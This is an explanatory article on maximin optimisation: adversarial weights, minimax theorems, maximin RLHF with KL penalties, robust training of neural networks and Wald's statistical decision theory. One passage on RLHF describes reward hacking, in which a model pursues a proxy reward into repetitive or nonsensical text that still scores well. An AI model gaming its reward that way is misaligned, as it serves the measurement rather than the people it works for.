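# Maximin optimisation: choosing a policy for its least-favoured reward, and its use in AI alignment

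## The maximin rule read as a game

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options that each have several scores. A decision-maker who follows it takes the option whose worst score is highest. The name is short for "maximise the minimum", and writers who count losses instead of gains call the same rule minimax. Statisticians use it for decisions under uncertainty, and political philosophers use it for questions of fairness. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, researchers use it to train a system on several rewards, which are numbers that measure how good an action or an answer is by some standard.

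### An example with two rewards

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, apply the rule to systems with several goals, such as a traffic light that should keep waiting times short on every road into a junction. In their slides for the paper, they add an example from language models. A user asks how to stay awake all night to finish a project. One reply recommends high doses of caffeine pills and skipping meals, which is helpful for the project but unsafe. Another recommends calm music and regular breaks, which is safe but does little for the project. The table below adds a reply between these two and lists invented scores out of ten for all three.

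| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine pills, no meals | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Some coffee, then a nap | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Calm music and breaks | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The average objective (also called utilitarian) is the equally weighted mean of the rewards, and it selects the pills. Maximin selects the coffee and the nap, because 4 is the highest number in the last column. A choice's least-favoured reward is the one on which it does worst, which is safety for the pills and helpfulness for the other two replies.

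Both choices depend on the rewards' units. If safety were scored out of 100 instead of 10, its scores would be 20, 50 and 80. Maximin would then pick the pills, whose lowest score would be 10, for helpfulness, and the average objective would pick the music. So someone has to put the rewards on a common scale before either rule's choice means much.

### Policies and mixtures

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses "policy" to mean a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so the model need not give the same response to a prompt every time. A policy's expected reward is its average reward over many draws. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same situation, and mixed, or randomised, if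 it chooses at random among several.

Allowing a policy to mix replies changes the maximin choice in the table. A policy that recommends the pills half the time and the music half the time has an expected helpfulness of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and an expected safety of (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Its lowest expected reward is therefore 5, which beats the 4 of the coffee and the nap. Maximin would choose neither the pills nor the music alone, and the music has the lowest minimum of the three. However, the guarantee applies only to the average over draws, and each user still gets a reply that scores 2 for safety or 0 for helpfulness.

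Write *K* for the number of rewards and $J_k(\pi)$ for the expected value of reward *k* under policy $\pi$. The maximin value is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k=1,\dots,K} J_k(\pi),$$

the highest level to which any allowed policy can raise the lowest expected reward. In the table it is 4 if the model must stick to one reply and 5 if it may mix.

A result is Pareto-optimal if no policy can raise one of the rewards without lowering another. When only the three fixed replies are available, all three are Pareto-optimal. Once mixing is possible, the coffee and the nap, at (4, 5), are no longer Pareto-optimal, because the half-and-half policy is better on helpfulness and equal on safety. Byeon and colleagues repeat a rule from earlier work that a policy which maximises a non-decreasing function of the rewards is Pareto-optimal. For the minimum, this rule can fail when results tie. The results (5,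 5) and (5, 9) have the same minimum, so maximin ranks them equally, although the second is better. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst reward.

The same two results show that maximin does not require the rewards to be equal. The half-and-half policy makes them equal, as maximin solutions often do when the rewards conflict, because a policy can then give up any surplus on one reward to raise the other. Where no such trade is possible, maximin puts no limit on the higher reward.

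### The adversary who picks the weights

Scalarisation means turning several rewards into one number. One way to do it is to take the minimum. Another is to use a weighted sum with fixed weights, which gives the average objective when the weights are equal. Park and colleagues point out that with a weighted sum, a developer can add up the weighted rewards at every step and hand the total to any standard method for a single reward. The minimum does not allow this. Suppose the model answers two users, one about the pills and the other about the music. The lower score is 2 in the first exchange and 0 in the second, which adds up to 2. But helpfulness and safety each add up to 10 over the two exchanges, so the minimum of the totals is 10. A method that took the minimum in each exchange would therefore optimise the wrong quantity.

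There is a way back to weighted sums. For any policy,

$$\min_{k} J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(\pi),$$

where *w* ranges over all lists of *K* non-negative weights that sum to one. The reason takes one line: a weighted average of some numbers can never fall below the smallest of them, and it reaches the smallest when all the weight sits there. If several rewards tie for lowest, any division of the weight among them gives the same score, as Byeon and colleagues note.

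The right-hand side describes an opponent. A learner picks a policy, and an adversary looks at it and picks the weights that make its weighted score as low as possible. These are the worst-case weights for that policy. Whatever the learner gains the adversary loses, so the two play a zero-sum game, and a learner who wants the best score against this adversary must maximise

$$\min_{w} \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi),$$

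which by the identity is the lowest expected reward. "Protect the worst-served reward" and "do well against an adversary who picks the weights" are therefore the same problem. In the example the adversary answers the pills by putting all weight on safety, for a score of 2, and answers the coffee and the nap by putting all weight on helpfulness, for a score of 4. Against the half-and-half policy the adversary has nothing to exploit, since every weighting gives 5.

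The weights can also show whether the learner could do better. Suppose the adversary puts 3/8 of the weight on helpfulness and 5/8 on safety. The pills then score 3.75 + 1.25 = 5, the music scores 0 + 5 = 5, and the coffee with the nap scores 1.5 + 3.125 = 4.625, so every mixture of the three has a weighted score of at most 5. A policy's lowest reward cannot exceed its weighted score, so no policy can raise the minimum above 5, and the half-and-half policy is optimal. The minimax theorem settles whether an adversary can always find weights that close the gap in this way, so that it makes no difference who moves first.

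The learner cannot fix those weights and ignore the adversary. At 3/8 and 5/8 the pills alone score as well as the mixture, so a learner who only maximises the weighted sum may recommend pills to everybody and leave safety at 2. Park and colleagues show the same problem with an example from the earlier literature, in which three actions have the rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With equal weights, each of the first two actions reaches the best weighted score, 1.5 per step, but leaves one reward at zero. An even mixture of the two has the same weighted score and gives 1.5 on both rewards. With any other weights, one of the two lopsided actions scores best on its own. No fixed weighting in this example therefore singles out the balanced policy, which at best ties with the lopsided actions.

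### What the list of rewards can stand for

The algebra is the same whatever the rewards measure. In some problems, using the minimum needs no justification. Byeon and colleagues mention a computing job whose subtasks run on different machines. The job finishes when its slowest subtask does, so the worst time determines when the whole job is done. Usually, though, using the minimum has to be justified, and the justification depends on what the columns of the table stand for.

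The columns may stand for states of the world. For example, the person who asks about staying awake may be healthy or have a weak heart, and the model cannot tell which. The pills would then score 10 in the column for a healthy user and 2 in the column for a user with a weak heart. Only one of these states is real, so the adversary's weights are probabilities, chosen pessimistically. The argument for maximin here depends on not knowing how common weak hearts are among such users, since someone who knew could calculate the expected score of each reply directly.

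If the columns stand for people or groups, there may be no uncertainty at all. Some users want the project done whatever it takes, others put their health first, and one model has to serve both. A group's weight then expresses how much it counts, and the reason for attending to the minimum is fairness to whoever comes off worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this interpretation to train a single language model for several groups of users. Its objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, an idea best known from the philosopher John Rawls.

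The columns can also hold two estimates of what a single user wants, which disagree about the three replies. At most one estimate is right, and possibly neither is. The weights then express how far to trust each estimate, and the argument for maximin is caution, since the policy should do tolerably well whichever one turns out to be correct. More data about the user may show that one estimate is wrong, so that a developer can drop it, whereas more data about two groups who disagree only gives a more exact measure of their disagreement.

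The half-and-half policy is the maximin solution in all these cases because the numbers are the same, but a reason for choosing it in one case may not apply in another. The view that a fair policy must attend to the worst-served group does not by itself give a reason to be cautious about two estimates of one person's wishes. Likewise, a statistician's reason for pessimism about unknown states does not show that any group is owed anything.

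### Rewards learned from human comparisons

The scores in the table were given, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, so developers estimate the reward from people's choices. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between pairs of responses to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Third, they train the language model further so that its responses score highly on the reward model.

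The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible under this formula.

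The formula uses only differences between scores, so, as Lambert remarks, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The constant doesn't change which policy is best under a single reward model or a fixed weighted sum of several, because it shifts all policies equally. But it can change which policy maximin chooses. If 10 is added to every safety score in the table, helpfulness becomes the least-favoured reward for all three replies and maximin switches to the pills, which the average objective picks both before and after the change. The comparisons cannot determine the right zero point, so anyone who takes a minimum over several reward models has to choose it in some other way.

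The last step of RLHF does not maximise the learned reward outright. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and a model that pursues it too hard can drift into repeated or nonsensical text that still scores well, a form of reward hacking (raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose). Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before the preference training, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

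$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, taken over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the policy favours responses that the reference model would hardly ever give. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Lambert shows that the best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

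With *K* reward models in place of one, the maximin version of the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty is the same whichever reward is lowest, so placing it inside or outside the minimum makes no difference. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained for different preferences, compares maximin training with the more common multi-objective form of RLHF, which maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. In the weighted-sum form, the developer chooses the weights in advance, whereas in maximin training they depend on which reward is lowest under the current policy.

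## When the worst case can be optimised

Maximin training searches for the policy that scores best against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the weights. The search would be easier if the adversary had to announce the weights first, because the developer would only have to maximise an ordinary weighted sum. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order of moves doesn't affect the score. But the theorem covers only the score, so a developer who has found the right weights may still end up with the wrong policy.

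The example with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) shows both facts. The table lists the three actions as A, B and C, along with a policy that mixes A and B.

| Choice | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Lowest | Score at weights (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B, each half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### The minimax theorem and its conditions

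Suppose the learner must stick to one action. If the learner moves first, C is the best choice and guarantees 1. If the adversary moves first and puts weight *w* on reward 1 and 1 − *w* on reward 2, then A scores 3*w*, B scores 3(1 − *w*) and C scores 1. The learner then picks the action with the highest score, so the adversary chooses *w* = 1/2, which makes that score as low as possible, at 1.5. The learner therefore gains 0.5 by moving second.

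Moving second can never hurt the learner. Take any policy and any weights. The policy's lowest expected reward is at most its weighted score, and its weighted score is at most the best that any policy can reach at those weights. Hence

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{w}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi).$$

If the learner must choose a single action, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.5. If it can mix actions, the left side rises to 1.5, because an equal mix of A and B guarantees that score. This equals the right side, which stays at 1.5 because a mixture's weighted score is an average of its actions' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

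John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that the two sides of the inequality are equal in every finite game of this kind. His theorem assumes that each player chooses from a simplex, the set of all lists of a given length whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. The possible probabilities of three actions form a simplex, as do the possible weights on two rewards. The theorem also assumes that the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's choice while the other's stays fixed. Under these assumptions the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Here the saddle point is the half-and-half policy together with the weights (1/2, 1/2). No policy scores above 1.5 at those weights, and no weights give that policy a score below 1.5.

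Thirty years later, *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) proved a version that covers many more games. It requires both sets of choices to be convex and compact, and places conditions on the payoff's shape and continuity. Each condition rules out one way the order of moves could matter.

A set of policies is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. The gap between 1 and 1.5 is an example of what can happen when the set is not convex. The adversary's set has to be convex as well. If the adversary had to name a single reward in advance and could not split the weight between rewards, the learner could collect 3 by playing A or B.

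Compactness means, roughly, that a set is bounded and includes its own edges. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, whoever moves second can win almost certainly, even against an opponent who randomises, by naming a large enough number. Sion showed that one compact set is enough to make the two sides equal. The weights on a finite list of rewards always form a compact set, so this problem never arises in maximin training. Sometimes, though, no policy attains the maximin value. For example, if every action had to have a probability above zero, the learner could get arbitrarily close to 1.5 by making C rare, but could never reach it.

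The payoff must also be concave in the policy or meet Sion's weaker condition. It is concave if a mixture scores at least the average of what its parts score. Expected reward is concave because a mixture's expected reward equals that average. Sion's condition requires only that, for any level, the policies scoring at least that level form a convex set. Some games fail both conditions. Suppose the learner picks a number *x* between 0 and 1, the adversary picks a number *y* in the same range, and the learner receives $(x-y)^2$. If the adversary moves second, it copies *x* and the learner gets 0. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is 1/2, and the learner gets 1/4 by picking 0 or 1. Both players choose from convex, compact sets, but the payoff is convex in *x* rather than concave.

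On the adversary's side, a weighted sum is linear in the weights, which is more than Sion needs.

Sion's continuity condition rules out certain jumps in the payoff, and he gave an example to show that he could not simply drop it. Both players again pick numbers from 0 to 1. The learner gets 0 if it picks a number below 1/2 and the adversary picks 0, or if it picks a number of at least 1/2 and the adversary picks 1. Otherwise it gets 1. The adversary can always hold the learner to 0 by moving second, but if the adversary moves first, the learner can always get 1. This difference cannot arise in the problem with A, B and C, because expected rewards over a finite set of actions change continuously with the probabilities.

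### The right weights and the wrong policy

The theorem suggests finding the weights that make the best weighted score as low as possible, then maximising the weighted sum at those weights. In the example, this gives the correct maximin value, 1.5, but it may not give the correct policy, because A, B and all their mixtures tie at (1/2, 1/2). They are all best responses to those weights, meaning that no other policy scores higher. C guarantees more than A or B does alone, but it is not a best response. The saddle-point policy is always one of the best responses to the adversary's weights, but the learner cannot tell which one from the weights alone.

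Park and colleagues describe the problem using linear programming, the optimisation of linear objectives under linear constraints. Finding the policy is one linear program, and finding the weights is its dual, a second program with the same optimal value. A solution to the dual doesn't directly give a solution to the original. This can mislead in practice, because the usual way to get a policy from a dual solution is to take the highest-scoring action in each situation, which here gives A or B depending on how the software breaks ties.

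The graph of the best weighted score against *w* is a V with its lowest point at *w* = 1/2, and the information is lost at that corner. To the right of it, A is the best response and the slope is +3, which is reward 1 minus reward 2 under A, while to the left B is the best response and the slope is −3. A policy with equal rewards corresponds to a slope of zero, but no part of the V is flat because the slope jumps from −3 to +3 at the corner. Park and colleagues prove that the best weighted score is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite, so other problems can have corners like this one.

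### A penalty that singles out one policy

The ambiguity disappears if the learner pays for moving away from a reference policy. This is the KL penalty from the training of language models, and it works here because it leaves exactly one best response to any weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use the penalised game to steer a language model while it generates text. The learner in their game solves

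$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\, w\cdot r(a) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $w\cdot r(a)$ is the weighted sum of the rewards of action *a*. (They multiply the rewards by a number λ instead of multiplying the penalty by β, so their λ is 1/β.) The KL divergence is convex in the policy, so subtracting it keeps the payoff concave. The payoff is still linear in the weights, and the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places.

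Once the weights are fixed, there is in effect a single reward, and the best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF:

$$\pi_w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{\,w\cdot r(a)/\beta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,w\cdot r(a)/\beta}\right].$$

Putting this definition into the objective and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, w\cdot r(a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(w) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w).$$

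The learner controls only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide, so $\pi_w$ is the one best response, and it scores $\beta\log Z(w)$. The adversary is left with the problem

$$\min_{w}\ \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,w\cdot r(a)/\beta}\right].$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. Son and colleagues point out that the search also covers far fewer numbers than a search for a policy would, since there is one weight per reward and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The weights that solve this problem give the policy directly, because the saddle-point policy must be a best response to them and there is only one best response.

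With a uniform reference policy, A and B are interchangeable, so the weights are again (1/2, 1/2). At β = 1 the exponential factors are $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ for both A and B, and $e \approx 2.72$ for C. Dividing each factor by their total gives probabilities of about 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233, so each expected reward is 3 × 0.384 + 0.233, or about 1.38. The table shows the results for other penalty strengths.

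| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Each expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 1.498 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.233 | 1.384 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 1.339 |

The penalty therefore causes a shortfall from 1.5, which shrinks to zero as β does. Park and colleagues reach the same probabilities with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability evenly, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. They prefer it to a general KL penalty because the algorithm then doesn't have to learn or store a reference policy, and they reduce the bonus as training goes on. Someone training a language model has less freedom to reduce the KL penalty, because it is also meant to limit reward hacking.

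On the graph, the penalty rounds off the corner of the V. The slope is still reward 1 minus reward 2 under the best response, but it now passes smoothly through zero, where the two rewards are equal.

The reference policy also affects the weights. Suppose it plays A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. At β = 1, the adversary puts about 0.32 on reward 1 and 0.68 on reward 2. The policy plays A and B about 43% of the time each and C about 15%, for an expected value of about 1.43 under each reward. The actions and their rewards are the same as before, but the reference policy already favours reward 1, so it takes a larger weight on reward 2 to move the learner away from that policy. A large worst-case weight is therefore a poor guide to how important a reward is, or even to how well the actions could serve it.

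### When the rewards end up equal

In every version of the example so far, the maximin policy has given the two rewards the same expected value. Park and colleagues give a condition for this, which they call the equaliser rule. If some Pareto-optimal policy gives all rewards the same expected value, the maximin policy also gives every reward that value. This is because a policy with a higher minimum would be better on all the rewards, which Pareto optimality rules out.

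A developer can also use the rule to choose other compromises by rescaling the rewards. Suppose the developer doubles reward 1 before the adversary compares it with reward 2. The maximin policy then plays A a third of the time and B two thirds, for rewards of 1 and 2 in the original units. Other scale factors lead to other points on the line between A and B. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot single out any of these points.

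At a saddle point, only the rewards with positive weight have to be equal. The weights there are the adversary's best answer to the policy, and an adversary who wants a low score puts weight only on the lowest rewards. So every reward with positive weight is at the minimum, and a reward with no weight may be higher. Son and colleagues reach this result for the penalised game using Lagrange multipliers, which are extra variables that enforce the constraints on the weights. They claim more broadly in the main text that the optimal weights equalise the expected rewards, but the derivation in their appendix shows this only for rewards with positive weight.

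Park and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can collect at most one object of one type and three of another, and the best achievable pair is (1, 3). Giving up objects of the second type would not let the agent collect more of the scarce type, and the adversary puts all the weight on the scarce type. But an agent that collects one object of each type gets (1, 1), which has the same minimum. Maximin therefore ranks the two results equally, and choosing (1, 3) requires a tie-break such as leximin.

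The KL penalty breaks this kind of tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference, even if another tied policy has higher rewards. Suppose two actions have rewards (1, 3) and (1, 1), and the reference policy is uniform. Every policy has a minimum expected reward of 1, so minimising the penalty selects the reference policy, whose expected rewards are (1, 2). This solution is unique, but always taking the first action would raise reward 2 without lowering reward 1. A developer who wants that improvement has to change the objective, either by using leximin or by adding a small term for the average of the rewards.

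### Minimum of the averages or average of the minimums

All of this concerns the lowest expected reward. It is easy to confuse with the expected value of the lowest reward, where someone takes the minimum for each outcome and then averages. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k r_k(a)\big] \;\le\; \min_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(a)\big],$$

and they can be far apart. Under the half-and-half policy every single draw leaves one reward at 0, so the expected minimum is 0 while the minimum of the expected rewards is 1.5. C scores 1 by both measures. A learner who maximises the expected minimum therefore picks C, which the maximin policy never plays.

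The two objectives differ in what the adversary knows. For the minimum of the expected rewards, the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but must choose the weights before the action is drawn. For the expected minimum, the adversary sees the action before choosing the weights. Randomising can therefore help the learner only under the first objective. The second is equivalent to maximising a single reward, the lowest reward of each action, so some fixed action is always among the best choices.

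The right objective depends on who receives the draws. If the two rewards represent two groups of users who each use the model thousands of times, each group receives something close to its average reward, and a policy that favours each group half the time may treat both well. If the rewards are the helpfulness and the safety of one reply, a safe reply to one user does not compensate another who got a dangerous one, so the expected minimum is closer to what the developer wants. The expected minimum is still an average over users, and it can tolerate a few very bad replies if the rest are good enough.

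When a policy acts over many time steps, an outcome is a whole run, and the order of the two operations matters in the same way. Park and colleagues note that earlier fair reinforcement learning methods that learn the value of each action tend to score the fairness of each run and optimise the average score, whereas their own method averages over runs first and optimises the fairness score of that average.

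### Neural networks

A neural network does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The set of all parameter values may be convex, but the expected reward is not concave in the parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not mix their policies. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter and plays A at 0, C at 1/2 and B at 1. Averaging the parameters of the models that play A and B gives the model that plays C, with rewards (1, 1), whereas an equal mix of the two policies would give (1.5, 1.5). Training is also not guaranteed to find the best parameters, even for a single reward.

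Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) showed in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* that part of the guarantee still holds if the learner may randomise over whole networks. They use losses rather than rewards, so the worst case is the largest loss, and they assume that all *m* losses lie between 0 and 1. Their method needs only a solver that takes any fixed weights and returns a solution whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest possible, where α = 1 means an exact solver. For neural networks, the solver is ordinary training on a weighted sum of the losses.

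Their method runs for *T* rounds. In each round the adversary gives more weight to the losses that have been high so far, by a rule known as multiplicative weights, and the solver returns a solution for the new weights. At the end the learner keeps all *T* solutions and draws one at random whenever it has to act. If τ is the smallest worst-case loss that any single solution can achieve, then

$$\max_{i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_i(x)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\,\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}},$$

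where $L_i(x)$ is the *i*-th loss of solution *x* and the average is over the random draw.

The proof has two steps. First, some solution keeps every loss at or below τ, so its weighted loss is at most τ whatever the weights, and the solver's weighted loss is therefore at most ατ in every round. Second, the adversary's rule ensures that its average payoff over the rounds is at most the square-root term below what it would have received by putting all the weight on the single worst loss from the start. That worst loss, averaged over the *T* solutions, is the learner's worst-case expected loss when it draws one of them at random. Neither step assumes anything about the shape of the set of solutions. With two losses and 100 rounds, the square-root term is about 0.12, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

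The result also holds for rewards, and the three actions show how it avoids the problem of ambiguous weights. At equal weights A and B tie, so suppose the solver returns A. Reward 1 now has the higher total, so the adversary moves weight to reward 2 and the solver returns B. The totals are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. After an even number of rounds the learner has equal numbers of As and Bs. Choosing one of them at random gives the half-and-half policy, although A and B each guarantee only 0 on their own.

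Requiring a single solution instead of a distribution makes the problem much harder. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single near-optimal solution is NP-hard in general, so no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even when the losses are linear and moderate in number, and the solver for weighted problems is exact.

The learner doesn't need a random draw if each loss is convex in the network's predictions, as squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers) are. It can average the predictions of the *T* networks instead. By convexity, the averaged prediction does at least as well on each loss as a random draw does on average, so the combined model has the same guarantee. For a language model, a random draw means picking one of the *T* models for each prompt and using it to write the whole response. Averaging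 the models' probabilities at each word generally gives a different policy, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. They corrupted the images in four ways, for example by altering the background or shrinking the digit, and scored each network by its loss on the corruption it handled worst. They repeated this with four sets of corruptions. Over ten runs per condition, their method clearly beat training on each corruption separately, alternating between corruptions, and keeping the weights equal throughout. The comparison with equal weights is the most informative because it removes only the adversary.

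With 50 networks, the better of two variants of their method had a worst-corruption loss of between 1.25 and 1.31 when it drew one network at random, and between 0.19 and 0.34 when it averaged all the networks' predictions. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth would give a loss of about 2.3. Averaging several classifiers usually lowers this kind of loss however they were trained, so the improvement from averaging is little evidence of how much the adversary contributed. The error bound does not apply to these figures as they stand, because the losses can exceed 1.

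The guarantee depends on the solver. Chen and colleagues have no proof that neural network training comes within a factor α of the best weighted loss, so they assume it does. The guarantee also depends on keeping the networks from all the rounds, which takes little storage for digit classifiers but a lot for large language models. A developer who updates the weights and one network together, and keeps only the network from the last step, doesn't have this guarantee. In the example, the solution from the last round is A or B alone.

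## Wald's minimax rule in statistics and its rivals

Between 1939 and 1950, the mathematician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics in which the minimax rule was central. In his problems, the columns of the table are states of the world, and the decision-maker can collect data before choosing. Wald counted losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the state with the largest expected loss.

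### The statistician and Nature

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of factory goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Checking every item would cost too much, so the inspector first chooses a decision function, a rule for how many items to check and what to decide after each possible result. Its risk in a given state, here a given proportion of defective items, is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the checks. These expectations average only over the random choice of sample, so a decision function has a separate risk for each proportion.

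Some decision functions are easy to rule out. Wald compares two ways of judging from nine measurements whether the mean of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution is below zero, one using their average and the other their median. The average has lower risk in every state where a mistake carries a loss and the same risk elsewhere, so nobody who cares only about risk should use the median. Usually, though, each of two decision functions has lower risk in some states, and the statistician has to decide which states matter more.

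A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives each state a probability before the data arrive, and chooses the decision function with the lowest average risk under that prior, called the Bayes rule. Wald thought that statisticians often had no grounds for assuming that a prior existed, and that when one did exist they usually didn't know it. He considered it reasonable then to use the minimax rule, which makes the highest risk as low as possible.

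Wald defined risk and studied minimax rules in a 1939 paper. By the time of *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), he had recognised the problem as a zero-sum game in which Nature picks the state, the statistician picks the decision function, and the statistician loses an amount equal to the risk. An unknown quantity can usually take infinitely many values, so Wald extended von Neumann's theorem to infinite sets of choices.

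Wald admitted that the comparison with a game was imperfect, because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He argued that since the statistician doesn't know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile. This is a weak argument, since a choice can be unknown without being hostile, and the economist John Harsanyi later objected to maximin because it attends to the worst case however unlikely that case is. But Wald also used the game to prove results that don't depend on pessimism. Under quite general conditions, any decision function that is neither a Bayes rule for some prior nor a limiting case of one can be replaced by one that is, and the replacement is at least as good in every state and better in some. A statistician who rejects minimax can still use this result to narrow the choice of decision function.

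### Least favourable priors

Nature can also randomise its choice of state, and the distribution it uses is a prior. The least favourable prior is the one for which the lowest average risk that any decision function can achieve is highest. It corresponds to the adversary's worst-case weights, but over states instead of rewards.

Wald used such priors to find minimax rules. Write $r(\theta,\delta)$ for the risk of decision function $\delta$ in state $\theta$, and $r(\xi,\delta)$ for its average under the prior $\xi$. Suppose that $\delta_\xi$ is the Bayes rule for $\xi$ and that its risk is the same in every state. Then for any other decision function $\delta$,

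$$\max_\theta r(\theta,\delta)\ \ge\ r(\xi,\delta)\ \ge\ r(\xi,\delta_\xi)\ =\ \max_\theta r(\theta,\delta_\xi).$$

The first step holds because a maximum is never below an average, and the second because $\delta_\xi$ has the lowest average risk under $\xi$. The last step holds because the risk of $\delta_\xi$ is constant, so its average equals its maximum. So no decision function has a lower worst-case risk than $\delta_\xi$. The prior $\xi$ is also least favourable, because $\delta_\xi$ has the same average risk under any other prior, so the lowest average risk achievable under that prior can be no higher.

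A rule with constant risk need not be minimax unless it is also a Bayes rule. Suppose an inspector tosses a coin to decide whether to accept or reject the batch, and either mistake carries a loss of 1. The inspector's risk is then 1/2 in every state. If checking the whole batch carries a loss of less than 1/2, doing so would give the inspector a lower risk in every state.

### Estimating a coin's bias

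The standard example is a coin that lands heads with unknown probability *p*. A statistician tosses it *n* times, sees *X* heads and estimates *p*, with squared error as the loss. The obvious estimate, the frequency *X*/*n*, has risk *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is highest for a fair coin, at 1/(4*n*).

Now suppose the statistician adds *a* imaginary heads and *a* imaginary tails to the data before calculating the frequency. The estimate becomes (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*), which is closer to 1/2. This reduces the random variation but introduces a bias unless the coin is fair. The risk is the variance plus the square of the bias:

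$$\frac{n\,p(1-p) + a^2(1-2p)^2}{(n+2a)^2} \;=\; \frac{a^2 + (n-4a^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

The right-hand side uses the fact that $(1-2p)^2 = 1-4p(1-p)$. If $a=\sqrt n/2$, the term that contains *p* disappears and the risk is the same for every coin. The estimate is then

$$\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{with risk}\qquad \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

The estimate is also a Bayes rule. With squared error, the Bayes estimate is the average of *p* after seeing the data. If the prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to *a*, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{a-1}$, this average is (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*). The estimate is the case *a* = √*n*/2, so it is minimax, and the beta distribution with that value of *a* is a least favourable prior.

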